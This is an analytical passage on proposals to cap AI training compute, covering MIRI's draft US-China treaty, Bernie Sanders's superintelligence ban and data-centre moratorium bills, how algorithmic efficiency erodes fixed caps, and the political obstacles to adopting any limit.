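Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, has three limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models already exceeded 10^24, and anyone can download many of them.
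- A run above 10^22 needs approval. The developer must show its code and data to an international technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing.

Governments would track chips to detect violations. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, move it to a declared facility and register it. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

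Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, and would reach the level that needs approval in about a week:

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds

One cluster would take about two years to reach the 10^24 ceiling. A company that secretly linked a hundred such clusters, with chips worth about $50 million in total, might reach it in little more than a week. The draft therefore counts chips that work together over a network as a single cluster.

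Chips could eventually automate some of the inspectors' work. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that report their location, connect only to approved chips, or stop working after a licensed amount of training. Scher and colleagues think today's chips are not secure enough for this, so inspectors would need physical access.

Governments would also have to agree on which operations count toward a cap. Aguirre's definition of training compute in *Keep the Future Human* includes the operations used to prepare the data. Without that rule, a company could use 10^26 operations to have one model write training examples, train a second model on them, and report only the second run.

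The MIRI draft allows exceptions, even above the ceiling, for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. The head of the technical body could change the ceiling at once if waiting would be dangerous, but only for 30 days. After that, the change would need the consent of both the United States and China.

### Proposals for a cap or a pause

The idea of a compute cap is older than the framework laws. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above an agreed amount of compute and creating an international agency to enforce the ban. In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan for policymakers that begins with safety and also relies on a treaty.

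In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders brought the idea to Congress in two bills. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Licensing would then replace the cap, and companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Because the pause has no end date, a president could apparently prolong it by leaving the department short of staff.

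The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. According to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who broke the rules could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

Sanders's earlier U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. It covers any site used for AI "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts that has the dense power supply or liquid cooling AI chips typically need.

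| | MIRI treaty draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Data Center Moratorium Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training above 10^24 operations | Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more, during the pause | Building and upgrading AI data centres |
| Where it applies | Every country that joins | United States, with a duty to seek international agreements | United States, with a ban on exporting AI hardware to countries without comparable laws |
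| Who checks | American and Chinese inspectors and a technical body | New federal department | Secretary of Energy, with subpoenas and inspections |
| When it ends | When superintelligence no longer poses catastrophic danger | When the department has staff and rules | When Congress passes certain protections, including federal review of AI products before release, and expressly ends it |

The moratorium wouldn't limit training in data centres that already exist. Suppose one of them has 14,000 H100s and runs them at 40% of full speed. It would pass 10^26 operations in about seven months:

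10^26 ÷ (14,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 18 million seconds

Both numerical limits are far below current practice. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If he is right, the Sanders pause starts at a hundredth of that level and the MIRI ceiling is a thousandth.

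### How better algorithms weaken a cap

The main technical objection is that a fixed cap becomes looser every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations. Several leading Claude models already used fewer than 10^26 operations.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of ability, then estimated how quickly training was becoming more efficient. Their estimate is about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer under a cap of 10^26 could, after two years, build a model that would once have needed 36 times as much compute:

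10^26 × 6 × 6 = 3.6 × 10^27

That is more than Sacks's figure for today's leading models. A cap of 10^26 adopted in December 2026 could therefore allow models stronger than any of them by the end of 2028. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which gives 9 × 10^26 after two years, nearly today's frontier.

Each tenfold cut in the compute cap delays a given level of ability by about 15 months if the compute needed to reach it falls sixfold a year, and by about 25 months if it falls threefold. But these rates are averages, and the compute needed can drop suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

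Progress might slow under a cap, because researchers could no longer try their ideas in the largest training runs. It might also speed up as AI does more of the research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. A cap on training doesn't directly prevent this use of AI, since a company can still run an existing model as much as it likes.

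Efficiency also makes cheating easier to hide. Hardware improves too, by about 1.3 times a year for the same money, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). But the algorithms matter more. If 16 H100s are the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored today, two years of sixfold gains would reduce the safe size to less than half of one chip:

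16 ÷ 36 ≈ 0.44

### Keeping a cap effective

Supporters of caps know about this problem, and one answer is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. To offset sixfold gains a year, a cap of 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^22 after five years. Sixteen H100s could do that much training in about nine days, so inspectors would have to look for violations in ordinary offices and eventually on home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is feasible and consider it morally undesirable.

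Their treaty also makes permanent reductions difficult, because either the United States or China could veto each one. An automatic yearly cut would avoid repeated negotiations, but the parties would have to guess the rate of progress in advance.

Scher and colleagues therefore also want to *restrict research* into better algorithms. Developers of medium-sized models could use only techniques on an approved list. Governments would watch for banned research through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers, which the draft describes as feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This is the most direct answer to the objection, but also the hardest to accept. An algorithm can fit in a short file, so it is much easier to hide than a data centre. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only because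 they think the alternative could be extinction.

A *capability trigger* would limit what models can do, regardless of how much compute they need. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason objects that this would cover existing products, because the bill's sponsors have said today's models can already automate such research. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that repeatedly builds better AI, but its drafters would still have to define how much automation to allow.

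*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler test, under which a company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. An auditor could check that date more easily than a model's capabilities, although the company might still secretly use a newer model.

They also suggest regulating how companies divide their compute. Companies might have to spend at least 70% on running models for outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Better algorithms would let companies do more with that 5%, so the government would measure models' abilities and adjust the shares.

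This plan depends on companies honestly recording what each chip does. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every task for auditors. They concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies try to evade it, but argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%.

### A limit that companies can't set for themselves

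A cap is the alternative least compatible with the duty to publish and follow a framework. A framework can be of some use in audits, licensing and lawsuits, but a cap needs a register of chips, which no framework provides. The main part of the state laws that could be reused for a cap is their method of counting operations.

A company could write a compute limit into its framework, but it could also raise the limit and publish a justification, like the developer that raised its biology threshold from 20 tasks to 50. It would have good commercial reasons to do so if its rivals kept scaling up. For a similar reason, Anthropic made its promise to delay depend partly on its competitors.

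A country that pauses also gives its rivals time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the limit elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Lifland and colleagues argue that the United States should still be willing to start alone. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms, so a slowdown in the United States would leave them less to copy. That would lengthen the six months, though it is hard to know by how much. They still see a domestic slowdown as a first step towards an international one.

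### Why no law contains a cap

There is some evidence that the common model helped keep caps out of the law. A cap would need reports from operators of large computing clusters, and SB 1047 required such reports but SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't. Companies can also point to their frameworks when someone proposes a stricter limit. Casar evidently expected this argument. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him as saying that relying on voluntary commitments based on companies' own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

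The cost and difficulty of caps explain their absence much better than framework laws do. In March 2023 more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for a government moratorium if companies refused. Miotti proposed his treaty that November. Governments adopted neither the moratorium nor the treaty, and no framework law existed at the time that could have prevented them. No country appears to have adopted a compute cap since, though many have no framework law.

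Opponents' objections also concern cost and difficulty. When AI companies proposed a slowdown in September 2026, Trump rejected it because he wanted to stay ahead of China, according to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*. The executive who had made the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable. Casar said some people in the industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sacks opposed even a 10^25 safety threshold because of its costs for smaller developers. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

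Public opinion is a less likely obstacle. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the November elections. These votes don't prove support for a cap, because people also oppose data centres for reasons such as noise or higher electricity bills. But a town can refuse a data centre without China's agreement, and it still benefits if the company builds somewhere else.
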